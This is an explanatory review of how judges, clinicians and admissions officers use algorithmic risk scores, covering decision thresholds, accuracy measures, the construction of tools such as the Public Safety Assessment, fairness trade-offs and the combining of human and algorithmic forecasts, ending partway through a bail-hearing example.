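# Human judgement and algorithmic forecasts of individual outcomes: how they compare, how they are combined, and when overrides help

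## People and algorithms as forecasters of one person's outcome

Courts, employers, hospitals and child-protection agencies regularly have to act before they know whether a defendant will return for trial, an applicant will stay in the job or a tumour is malignant. Many now consult an algorithm, which here means any fixed rule that turns recorded facts about a person into a forecast, from a points table that a clerk can add up by hand to a machine-learning model. The algorithm's forecast for one person, either a probability or a rank, is a risk score. Institutions often attach a recommendation to it, such as "release" for everyone below a cut-off. A human usually still decides, and may override the algorithm by departing from its recommendation or score category. Research on how well this works comes from several disciplines. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review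 of risk assessment in criminal courts, that differences in terms and assumptions make it hard to tell what the findings show overall.

### One bail hearing

Suppose police have arrested a 24-year-old man for theft, and a judge must decide whether to release him until trial or detain him. The judge has a file with the charge and the man's record, sees him, and hears the lawyers. The judge also has a risk score, which gives a 20% chance that he will miss a court date if released. Such hearings are routine in the United States. In New York City, judges base the decision on whether they expect the defendant to fail to appear, according to *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024).

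In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges choose between release on a signature and cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm that the county tried out, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses age and criminal history to produce separate scores for the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A second formula combines the three scores with other considerations, including how much misbehaviour the jurisdiction is prepared to risk, to produce a recommendation.

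A forecast is separate from the decision it informs. Court records can help estimate how likely a defendant is to miss his court date, but whether a 20% chance is too high depends on how much harm a missed hearing does compared with a stay in jail. Two judges can both accept the 20% estimate and still disagree, because one detains anyone above 15% and the other only those above 40%. The probability at which the recommended action changes is called the threshold. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) points out that a prediction affects nobody until a policy or decision rule sets how it is used. Much applied work does not specify such a rule. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) argue that machine learning is of little use to an institution that has not made the link between predictions and decisions clear.

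### What chance is high enough

A threshold depends on how someone weighs two kinds of mistake. A false positive is acting on someone who would not have had the outcome, such as jailing a defendant who would have appeared in court. A false negative is failing to act on someone who does have it, such as releasing a defendant who then misses his court date. Let B be the net benefit of acting on someone who would have the outcome, and H the harm of acting on someone who would not. If the chance of the outcome is p, acting does more good than harm when pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(B + H). When B is nine times H, the threshold is one in ten.

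Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, infer the trade-off a clinician accepts from the probability threshold the clinician uses, taking as their example a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A surgeon who performs advanced surgery at any probability of 10% or more accepts up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5%, which is a ratio of nineteen to one, to 40%, which is three to two. They could all have accepted the model's probabilities and still chosen different thresholds. A threshold of 50% has no special standing either. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) notes that guideline panels in medicine generally recommend other thresholds,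 and that their advice on colorectal cancer screening implies a higher threshold for people aged 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to 75.

Legal decision-makers differ at least as much. Monahan and Silver (2003), in *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, showed 26 judges five risk classes and asked at which one they would order short-term civil commitment, which means confining someone as a danger to others. Their answers varied greatly. As a group, the judges chose the class with a 26% chance of a violent act, which by the formula above means accepting nearly three needless commitments for each useful one.

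Jurors counted much lower probabilities as "likely". In *How Likely Is “Likely To Reoffend” in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, Knighton, Murrie and colleagues (2014) questioned 153 people in Texas who had just served on juries in such trials, where commitment depends on whether the offender is "likely" to offend again. Of these jurors, 81.7% considered a 15% chance "likely", and 53.6% considered a 1% chance "likely". Some states define the word as more likely than not, or above 50%, but Texas had no case law on the point.

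Stevenson and Mayson's *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* tries to estimate how dangerous a defendant must be to justify detention. They asked survey respondents to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime, and the median respondent rated a month in jail as bad as an aggravated assault. On that valuation, a month's detention is justified only if it prevents harm on the scale of a serious assault. For one widely used tool, even the highest risk group had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to detain forty people to prevent one such offence. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people who warrant detention on this reasoning. Their conclusion depends on counting the detainee's suffering in full, which they argue follows from the prohibition on punishment before trial. A judge who tacitly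 discounts that suffering, as they suspect the system does, will apply a much lower threshold to the same forecast.

### Measures of a good forecast

Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants, so that everyone's outcome comes to light, and 50 of them miss a court date. The base rate, meaning the share of the whole group who have the outcome, is 5%. An algorithm had scored all of them beforehand, with these results at a threshold of 10%:

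| | Missed court | Appeared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 10% or more | 30 (true positives) | 70 (false positives) | 100 |
| Score below 10% | 20 (false negatives) | 880 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that turn out right, here 910 in 1,000, or 91%. A rule that forecasts "will appear" for everybody is 95% accurate but finds none of the 50 people who fail to appear. The rarer the outcome, the more accurate such a rule is. Accuracy is misleading because it weighs false negatives and false positives equally, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. A 10% threshold implies that a false negative weighs nine times as much as a false positive. With those weights, the algorithm's errors total 70 + 9 × 20 = 250, and those of the "will appear" rule total 9 × 50 = 450. Van Calster and colleagues call accuracy an "improper" measure for almost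 any threshold of practical interest, because a wrong model can score better than one with the true probabilities.

Researchers who want a measure that does not depend on a threshold mostly report the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome was scored above a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two defendants who missed court had scores of 40% and 15%, and three who appeared had 30%, 10% and 5%, there are six ways to pair a defendant who missed court with one who appeared. The one who missed court has the higher score in five of those pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA. These tools rank such a pair correctly about two times in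 three, or slightly more often. The ovarian tumour model reached 0.91 in a test on new patients.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks people. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the tumour model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. The model would lose its calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of people given a 20% probability have the outcome. In the table, 30 of the 100 defendants at or above the threshold missed court. If the algorithm had given each of them a 60% chance of doing so, a judge who detains above 50% would have jailed all 100 because the algorithm overestimated the risk. Calibration therefore matters a good deal when a person compares the forecast with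 a threshold of their own, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies of criminal justice tools report it.

Neither measure can show that a model is worth using, because neither accounts for how much harm each kind of error does. Both also depend on how accurately the records capture the outcome. Rearrest is a poor measure of crime because many crimes go unreported and police resources vary from place to place. Records of missed court dates are more reliable.

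### Private information, noise and overrides

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write an algorithm's forecast at a bail hearing as f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age, charge and criminal history. They write the judge's forecast as g(X, U, ε). U is private information, the facts that the judge can see and the algorithm cannot. ε is noise, the variation in judgements of the same or equivalent cases that carries no information about the outcome.

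Information that the algorithm lacks can greatly improve a judge's forecast. Suppose an algorithm gives each of 100 defendants a 20% chance of missing court, and 20 of them would miss it. Twenty-five of the 100 come to the hearing with a relative who promises to bring them back, and only 2 of those 25 would miss their court date, compared with 18 of the other 75. A judge who notices the relative can replace the 20% forecast with 8% for defendants who came with one and 24% for the rest.

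Noise has the opposite effect. If two judges read the same file and one puts the chance at 10% and the other at 40%, at least one of them is wrong, and the gap between their estimates carries no information about the defendant. The same is true if one judge would say 15% in the morning and 30% late in the afternoon. A fixed rule gives the same file the same score every time. Judges have trouble telling private information (U) from noise (ε). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count expressions of remorse as private information and demeanour as noise, but the two must look much alike across a courtroom. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude from bail records that judges tend to respond to noise as if it were signal.

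An override can therefore have different causes. A judge who detains the man with the 20% score against a recommendation to release him may have a lower threshold for detention than the formula, may know something that raises his estimated risk to 35%, or may be reacting to something irrelevant. The judge may also have aims that the forecast outcome doesn't cover, known as omitted payoffs. In sentencing, for example, judges consider retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of a new offence.

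Override rates alone cannot distinguish these causes. According to figures from Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decision in Dane County differed from the PSA's recommendation in about 24% of the cases in which the judge had seen it and 30% of the cases in which the judge had not. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2024) summarises work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang on another US jurisdiction, where judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. These judges may accept more risk than the algorithm's threshold allows, or they may see reassuring facts that the algorithm lacks. To tell the two apart, the researchers compared misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the misconduct expected if the algorithm had released the same number. The two would be equal for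 a judge who differed from the algorithm only in threshold.

Radiologists differ in how often they diagnose pneumonia in similar patients, and much of this difference comes from how accurately they judge who has it rather than how cautious they are. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) presents a method for separating skill from caution. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's account of the study, they missed more, and skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

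### Three questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research by three questions: whether the algorithm predicts the outcome at all, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people decide better when they have it.

An algorithm that predicts better than chance may not predict better than judges or improve their decisions. An AUC of 0.70 establishes that a score ranks defendants better than chance, but judges might rank them better than the score does because they have private information, or worse because their judgements are noisy. If the algorithm does forecast better than the judges, a court gains only where judges follow it in cases they would otherwise have got wrong. They may disregard it, or defer to it in cases where they have information it lacks. An algorithm that forecasts less accurately than the judge could still help if it made mistakes about different people.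 The PSA has measurable predictive power, but in Dane County its recommendations alone tended to misclassify more arrestees than the judge did, and giving them to the judge left the judge's error rate unchanged.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare the three questions to the phases of a drug trial, which test basic safety first, then performance against current practice, then the effect on patients at scale. They take the comparison from Kleinberg and colleagues. It is limited because a score, unlike a drug, affects the outcome only through a person who is free to ignore it.

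Each kind of study can answer only some of these questions. Validation studies, which check scores against what later happened, answer the first. Comparisons of experts and algorithms on the same cases answer the second, although written cases leave out much of the information and distraction a professional would encounter at work. Experiments that show a forecast to some participants and withhold it from others address the third, usually with lay volunteers and tidy case descriptions. Theory can establish when a person and an algorithm together could beat either alone, but not how often they do. Records of deployed systems show how often professionals override the algorithm and in which cases, but they have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for people who were treated one way, such as defendants who were released. Natural experiments, which use chance variation such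 as the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges, recover some of the missing outcomes and help answer the second and third questions, but they rely on assumptions. A randomised trial inside a working court or hospital answers the third most directly, though only for the tool and people in the trial.

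## How an algorithm turns records into a forecast

Anyone who builds a risk score has to begin with a recorded outcome. A court wants to know whether a defendant will return for trial and stay out of trouble, but it has records of warrants and arrests. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), therefore defines a failure to appear in *How the PSA Works* as a missed hearing to which the court responded with a warrant or something similar. Similarly, Dawes points out in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a graduate school would like to admit people who will flourish in their profession, but would have to wait at least twenty years after they graduate to find out who did.

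The builder also needs past cases, each with the facts known at the time and what happened afterwards. The PSA's developers had about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 US jurisdictions, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. According to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019), they examined many or all of the hundreds of facts available and kept the nine that best predicted the three outcomes across jurisdictions.

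### Fitting and testing a rule

A common way to turn such cases into a rule is logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts. With invented numbers, a county might arrive at this formula:

log-odds of missing court = −2.0 + 0.5 × (earlier failures to appear) + 0.7 (if under 23)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are useful here because a sum of weighted facts can be any number, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The formula 1/(1 + e^−L) converts log-odds L into a probability within that range.

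A 20-year-old with two earlier failures has log-odds of −2.0 + 1.0 + 0.7 = −0.3, or a 43% chance of missing court. A 40-year-old with no earlier failures has log-odds of −2.0, or a 12% chance. Each earlier failure multiplies the odds by e^0.5, about 1.65, and being under 23 multiplies them by e^0.7, about 2.01. Statisticians call these multipliers odds ratios. A computer finds the weights by searching for the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

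A rule fitted in this way also picks up chance patterns in the sample. If several of the young men in the records missed court because of the same snowstorm, the weight on youth will be too high. The builder therefore has to test the rule on cases not used to fit it. One method, cross-validation, is to split the cases into five parts, fit the rule on four, forecast the fifth, and repeat until every part has been forecast. *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice*, a guide for practitioners, treats performance in a new, separate sample as the only true measure of a tool.

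Published results can still overstate how well a tool predicts. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 validation studies and found that small studies, and studies co-written by a tool's developers, typically overestimated its performance. Trying many rules and reporting the test result of the best one also overstates performance, because that rule probably came first partly through luck.

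A rule can lose its calibration when it is used in a new place. Suppose another county has the same pattern of risk but fewer missed hearings overall. Lowering the constant in the formula from −2.0 to −2.5 reduces the 20-year-old's forecast from 43% to 31% and the 40-year-old's from 12% to 8%, without changing anyone's rank. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* describes such an adjustment to OxRec, a tool for forecasting reoffending, for use in the Netherlands. The researchers reset the baseline risk and then rescaled the weighted sum. As far as they knew, agencies were using other tools on new populations without any recalibration. They warn that recalibration is not enough if the individual facts predict very differently in the new population, and that researchers may then have to rebuild the tool.

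The last step is to set the threshold. For the PSA, local officials do this when they decide which release conditions go with which scores.

### From weights to points

Many deployed tools replace the fitted weights with small whole numbers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA's points appear to be odds ratios from a logistic regression, rounded to the nearest integer. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives these points for failure to appear:

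| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Failure to appear in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
| Failure to appear more than two years ago | 1 |

A second table converts the total, from 0 to 7, into a score from 1 to 6. Suppose the 24-year-old at the bail hearing has one earlier misdemeanour conviction and missed one hearing last year. He has 3 points, which convert to a score of 4. His age doesn't affect this score, but it does affect the separate score for a new arrest, where anyone under 23 gets two extra points. He scores 2 on that scale, and would score 3 if he were 22. The sums are simple enough to do by hand, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohib
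its manual scoring because people make mistakes.

Rounding loses some information. In the invented formula, the odds ratios of 1.65 and 2.01 both become 2 points. A 40-year-old with one earlier failure then ties with a 20-year-old who has none, although the formula gives them risks of 18% and 21%. Rounding creates ties in this example but never reverses the order of two people. A score of 4 out of 6 is also only a rank, so a judge who wants to compare it with a threshold needs to know what share of people with a 4 miss court in that county.

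### How little the weights matter

Dawes had evidence that even cruder rules can do well. He compared weights fitted by regression with equal weights, where the researcher puts every fact on a common scale, reverses the sign of those that predict lower outcomes, and adds them up. The figures below are correlations between forecast and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The figures for fitted weights come from cross-validation.

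| Outcome | Cases | Facts | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis rather than neurosis, psychiatric patients | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, graduate students in Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, graduate students in Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better for both groups of students and clearly worse for the patients. The number of cases helps explain this. Fitted weights are unstable in small samples, and by Dawes's estimate they need as many as 15 or 20 cases per fact before they beat equal weights on new people. The Illinois data had nine cases per fact and the psychiatric data had 78. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, also tried 10,000 sets of random weights for each problem, fixing only whether a fact should raise or lower the forecast. The resulting forecasts had average correlations of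 0.30, 0.51 and 0.39.

Weights can be this far off because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to rank people alike. If X and Y are two unrelated facts on a common scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes describes the best set of weights as lying on a "flat maximum", meaning that weights some way from the best predict almost as well. Choosing the right facts and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the forecast matter more, and he thought experts were good at both. The PSA's developers had 750,000 cases, which was plenty of data for fitting weights, so the case for whole-number points is that they are simple and probably reduce accuracy only slightly.

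### Boosted trees and short lists of facts

Machine learning methods can use more flexible rules. A decision tree sorts people by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has an earlier failure to appear and then whether they are under 23, and gives everyone in the same final group the same forecast. Gradient boosting adds together many small trees, each of which corrects the combined forecast of the trees before it.

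Suppose 20% of past defendants missed court. The program first forecasts 20% for everyone. A quarter of the defendants had missed court before, and 35% of them missed it again, against 15% of the rest, so the first forecast is 15 points too low for the first group and 5 points too high for the second. The first tree separates the two groups, and the program adds, say, a tenth of each correction, which moves the forecasts to 21.5% and 19.5%. It then fits another small tree to the remaining errors and adds a tenth of that. It stops, perhaps after several hundred rounds, when forecasts for cases set aside for testing no longer improve. For yes-or-no outcomes, programs usually add the corrections in log-odds, but the steps are the same.

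Trees can find patterns that a model with one weight per fact cannot express. Earlier failures might raise the risk a great deal for people under 23 and hardly at all for people over 40, and a tree can split on age first and then on failures. How much this helps depends on how common such patterns are in the data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the evidence is mixed on whether machine learning forecasts crime better than older methods. They suggest that its largest gains come with images, sound and text, whereas a criminal risk tool uses a short list of facts such as age, record and pending charges. They found only one criminal risk tool in use that relies on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Researchers use such models more often. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, built a tree model of bail risk to compare with judges.

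A long list of facts does not guarantee a large gain either. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that has followed children in large US cities since their birth around 1999. The researchers tried to forecast 484 outcomes at age 15 from more than 15,000 variables collected up to age nine, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for a rule that predicts the average for everyone. The median R² was 0.03, about what the judge in the earlier example gained by noticing which defendants had come with a relative.

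Cantrell and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, with a regression on the single most predictive fact for each outcome. The more complex models improved on its R² by a median of 0.01, or 0.06 in the most predictable tenth of outcomes. The gap was larger for height at 15, where the complex model had an R² of 0.62 and a regression on sex alone had 0.33. Adding the child's height percentile at nine raised the simple regression to 0.62 as well.

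These results don't transfer directly to bail. The models predicted outcomes six years ahead, while many deployed tools predict weeks or months ahead. They were also trained on about 2,100 families, far fewer than many agencies have on file. But more cases may not make up for missing information. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sivak and colleagues in which data from a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than data from a large population register, mostly because the survey data included whether people intended to have children.

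### Language models and large tabular models

Two newer kinds of model might do better. One is the large tabular model, a neural network trained in advance on many tables so that it can use a new table of past cases to forecast further rows without separate fitting. Cantrell and colleagues did not test one and regard its performance on their data as an open question. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares one such model, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees, on medical data. TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 to XGBoost's 0.828 on a diabetes dataset and 0.901 to 0.885 on a heart disease dataset, but both differences are smaller than the margins of variation reported with the scores. On two intensive care datasets, TabPFN-3 scored about 0.03 lower than XGBoost, a difference well outside those margins.

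Large language models, which learn from text, have done worse when they have to work from the table alone. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, small tables of past cases and had it classify new ones in a single pass without tools. On 11 datasets it did much worse than simple traditional methods. It was also the only one of nine methods to become less accurate as the number of columns grew, and from about 16 columns on it usually did no better than guessing the more common class. A language model that can run code could fit a logistic regression instead, but the forecast would then come from the regression. Garnelo and Czarnecki also found that the model had memorised the answers to several well-known datasets, so a language model's good score on a public dataset may not reflect any ability to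 forecast.

Language models might still help by bringing in general knowledge. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a model further trained on life histories from a long-running survey, written out as text. Its developers call its forecasts competitive and say that its prior knowledge makes up for a small sample, but they want reliable measures of its uncertainty before anyone applies it to individuals. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a language model's forecasts of which defendants would reoffend added nothing significant to the recorded facts. Those facts predicted reoffending poorly in that dataset, so there may have been little for any method to find. On this evidence, a court with a short table of facts has no strong reason to expect much better forecasts from either kind of model.

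### How accurate deployed tools are

The AUC range of 0.64 to 0.73 given earlier for six pretrial instruments comes from Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, who found only 11 studies up to the end of 2018. For sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger independent studies. Desmarais and colleagues describe their results as typically "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call theirs "poor to moderate". The pretrial range falls within the sentencing range, so the difference in wording reflects each field's conventions more than the tools' performance.

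Evidence on calibration is scarce in forensic psychiatry too. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, a review of 50 studies of people discharged from secure hospitals, found that 41 reported no measure of performance except the AUC. It rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias.

Better data and testing would improve these figures, but four difficulties would remain even for a tool with an excellent AUC.

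### Arrest is not crime

Suppose 20% of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The recorded rearrest rates will be 10% and 5%. An algorithm that uses neighbourhood, or facts that differ between the neighbourhoods, will forecast twice the risk for residents of the first, even though residents of both are equally likely to offend. Its forecasts will be perfectly calibrated for arrest, so validation against the same arrest records cannot reveal the problem.

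Desmarais and colleagues note that critics make this objection about race, since the data behind pretrial tools may reflect policing that targets people of colour. Leaving race out of the formula does not fully answer the objection because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, most tools use age, and Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white ones. Leaving out a characteristic can also do harm. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores sex can overestimate women's risk.

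Sometimes the recorded outcome is an earlier human decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a selective US university whose algorithm learned from past admissions to forecast an applicant's chance of admission. A high score means that the applicant resembles people the university previously admitted, which doesn't necessarily mean that the applicant would do well there.

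### Risk depends on what is done

A person's risk of missing court depends on whether the court simply releases them, sends reminders, sets bail or keeps them in jail. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe the usual risk score as a forecast of what happens if nobody intervenes. They argue that this forecast is not enough for deciding whether to intervene, because it does not show what the intervention would change.

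Three defendants might each have a 40% chance of rearrest if the judge requires no cash bail, and so receive the same risk score. Cash bail might lower the first defendant's chance to 10%, leave the second's at 40%, and raise the third's to 50%, perhaps because he loses his job while trying to find the money. Imai and colleagues therefore group defendants by what would happen under each decision: some would be rearrested either way, some under neither decision, some only without cash bail, and some only with it. Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, because the judge makes only one of the two decisions. Researchers have to estimate the effects by comparing people who were treated differently, which requires assuming that they know everything relevant that led the judge to treat those people differently.

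The outcomes in past records also depend on the conditions people were under at the time. If a county has begun sending text-message reminders since its records were collected, a score built on those records will probably overestimate how many people now miss court. *Triage Score* notes that, by the definitions used in its trial, people in jail cannot be rearrested or fail to appear, so a low count of bad outcomes may partly reflect time in jail.

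### Equally accurate models disagree about individuals

The flat maximum makes crude weights workable, but it also means that two equally accurate rules can score the same person very differently. Suppose two unrelated facts predict an outcome equally well, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average. A rule that counts the first fact double is as accurate as one that counts the second double. But a defendant who is two standard deviations above average on the first fact and one below on the second scores 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 under the first rule and 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 under the second. If scores follow a bell curve, he is in the riskiest tenth of defendants by the first rule and exactly average by the second.

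Two models can perform equally well overall yet give the same person different forecasts, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. For an experiment in a university admissions office, Lee and colleagues built two models with the same facts and the same method, but trained them on slightly different past data. Their overall performance was similar, yet they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Many of those applicants may have moved by only one tenth, which matters little to someone in the middle but a good deal to someone near a cut-off. An AUC cannot show which of two such models is right about a given person. An official who overrides one model may be choosing the forecast that an equally accurate model would have given.

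### Equal error rates and equal predictive value

People who want an algorithm to treat two groups alike may want equal error rates or equal predictive value. Error rates are equal when the algorithm wrongly flags the same share of people in each group who would not have the outcome, and misses the same share of those who would. Predictive value is equal when a flag is right equally often in both groups. If the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, an imperfect algorithm cannot meet both standards.

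Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in group A have the outcome, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. The middle column below shows group B with the same error rates as group A, and the last column shows it with the same predictive value.

| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the outcome | 280 | 140 | 140 |
| Flagged, without the outcome | 120 | 160 | 60 |
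| Share of those with the outcome flagged | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of those without the outcome flagged | 20% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 47% | 70% |

With equal error rates, a flag is right 70% of the time in group A but only 47% in group B, because B has more people without the outcome who can be flagged by mistake. Raising B's predictive value to 70% means cutting its false positives from 160 to 60. People who would not have the outcome are then more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

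The general relationship follows from the definitions. If b is the base rate, T the share of people with the outcome whom the rule flags, and V the share of flags that are right, then the false positive rate is

T × b/(1 − b) × (1 − V)/V

If two groups have the same T and V but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is right or the rule flags nobody who has the outcome. Using a different threshold for each group can bring some of the rates closer, but then two people with the same forecast can be treated differently because they belong to different groups.

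Which demand to relax depends partly on why the base rates differ. If group A's higher rate reflects heavier policing, as in the two neighbourhoods above, equal predictive value for arrest does not mean that flags identify people who commit crimes equally well in both groups. The same arithmetic applies to judges, whose decisions to detain or release defendants also have error rates and a predictive value for each group, although these are much harder to measure.

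## When a person and an algorithm together can beat either alone

An algorithm with an AUC of 0.7 makes wrong predictions about many people, and a judge who errs on different people might correct some of them. Researchers use the term complementarity when a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) expresses this as two conditions: the joint decision must be right more often than the person's and more often than the algorithm's. The first condition is often easier to meet. A poor forecaster can meet it by copying a good algorithm, but the algorithm alone would have done just as well.

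*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments. On average, people with an algorithm did better than people without one, but significantly worse than the better of the person and the algorithm working alone. The theory of combining forecasts helps explain this result.

### Averaging two forecasts

Suppose a university wants to forecast applicants' first-year marks on a scale from 0 to 100. An admissions officer's forecasts have a typical error of 12 marks and an algorithm's have a typical error of 10. Neither forecaster is too high or too low on average. The university could take a weighted average of the two forecasts, with weight w on the algorithm and 1 − w on the officer. The weight that gives the smallest error is

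w = (σH² − ρσHσM) / (σH² + σM² − 2ρσHσM)

σH is the standard deviation of the human's errors (12), σM is the standard deviation of the algorithm's errors (10, with M for machine), and ρ is the correlation between the human's errors and the algorithm's. If ρ is 0, the officer's error on an applicant does not help predict the algorithm's error. If ρ is close to 1, the officer and the algorithm tend to be wrong about the same applicants in the same direction.

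According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, the method goes back to Bates and Granger in 1969. The teaching notes *Combination of Forecasts* derive the weight from the variance of the combined error,

w²σM² + (1 − w)²σH² + 2w(1 − w)ρσHσM

by finding the value of w at which this is lowest. With a correlation of 0.2, the weight on the algorithm is (144 − 24)/(244 − 48), or 0.61, and the error of the mix is 8.4 marks. The table gives the results for other correlations.

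| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the algorithm | Error of the best mix | Error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 9.9 | 10.7 |

The officer is a worse forecaster than the algorithm, but when their errors are only weakly correlated, including the officer's view cuts the error substantially because the two sets of errors partly cancel. At a correlation of 0.9 they hardly cancel, and a plain average has an error of 10.7, which is worse than the algorithm alone. With these error sizes, a plain average beats the algorithm only if the correlation is below 0.65.

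If the officer's error is 12 and the algorithm's is 10, the officer's forecast earns a positive weight only when the correlation between their errors is below 0.83. If the officer's forecast were the algorithm's plus random noise, the correlation would be 10/12, or 0.83, and the best weight on the officer would be zero, since mixing in a noisy copy only adds noise. Below 0.83, the officer's forecasts contain useful information that the algorithm's lack. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, gives the general rule that both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the smaller error divided by the larger. An officer with an error of 20 would need a correlation below 0.5.

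The formula gives the officer's forecast a negative weight when the correlation is above 0.83. If the officer's forecast is higher than the algorithm's, the algorithm's is probably too high as well, and the university should adjust it downwards. Even at a correlation of 0.9, this reduces the error only from 10 to 9.9, which hardly justifies employing an officer for this purpose.

There is little reason to assume that the correlation between human and model errors is low in practice. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions for complementarity based on this correlation and reports that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make a model err in the opposite direction from people had limited effect.

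The university would also have to estimate σH, σM and ρ from past cases, and Claeskens and colleagues explain why this often goes badly. If the weight is estimated from separate data, the variance of that estimate, multiplied by the variance of the gap between the two forecasts, is added to the variance of the combined forecast's error. In the example with a correlation of 0.2, the gap has a variance of 196. If the estimated weight is typically off by 0.2, the added variance is 0.04 × 196, or about 8. This raises the error of the supposedly best mix from 8.4 to 8.9, which is worse than the 8.5 of a plain average. To estimate these weights, a court would need a record of what judges forecast before they saw the score and of what the defendants then did.

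### Updating on one fact

A judge at a bail hearing is more likely to start from the score and ask whether something about this defendant should change it. Suppose the 24-year-old's score is 20% and the threshold is 30%, so the recommendation is release. The judge then learns that the defendant lost his lodgings last week, a fact missing from the algorithm's data.

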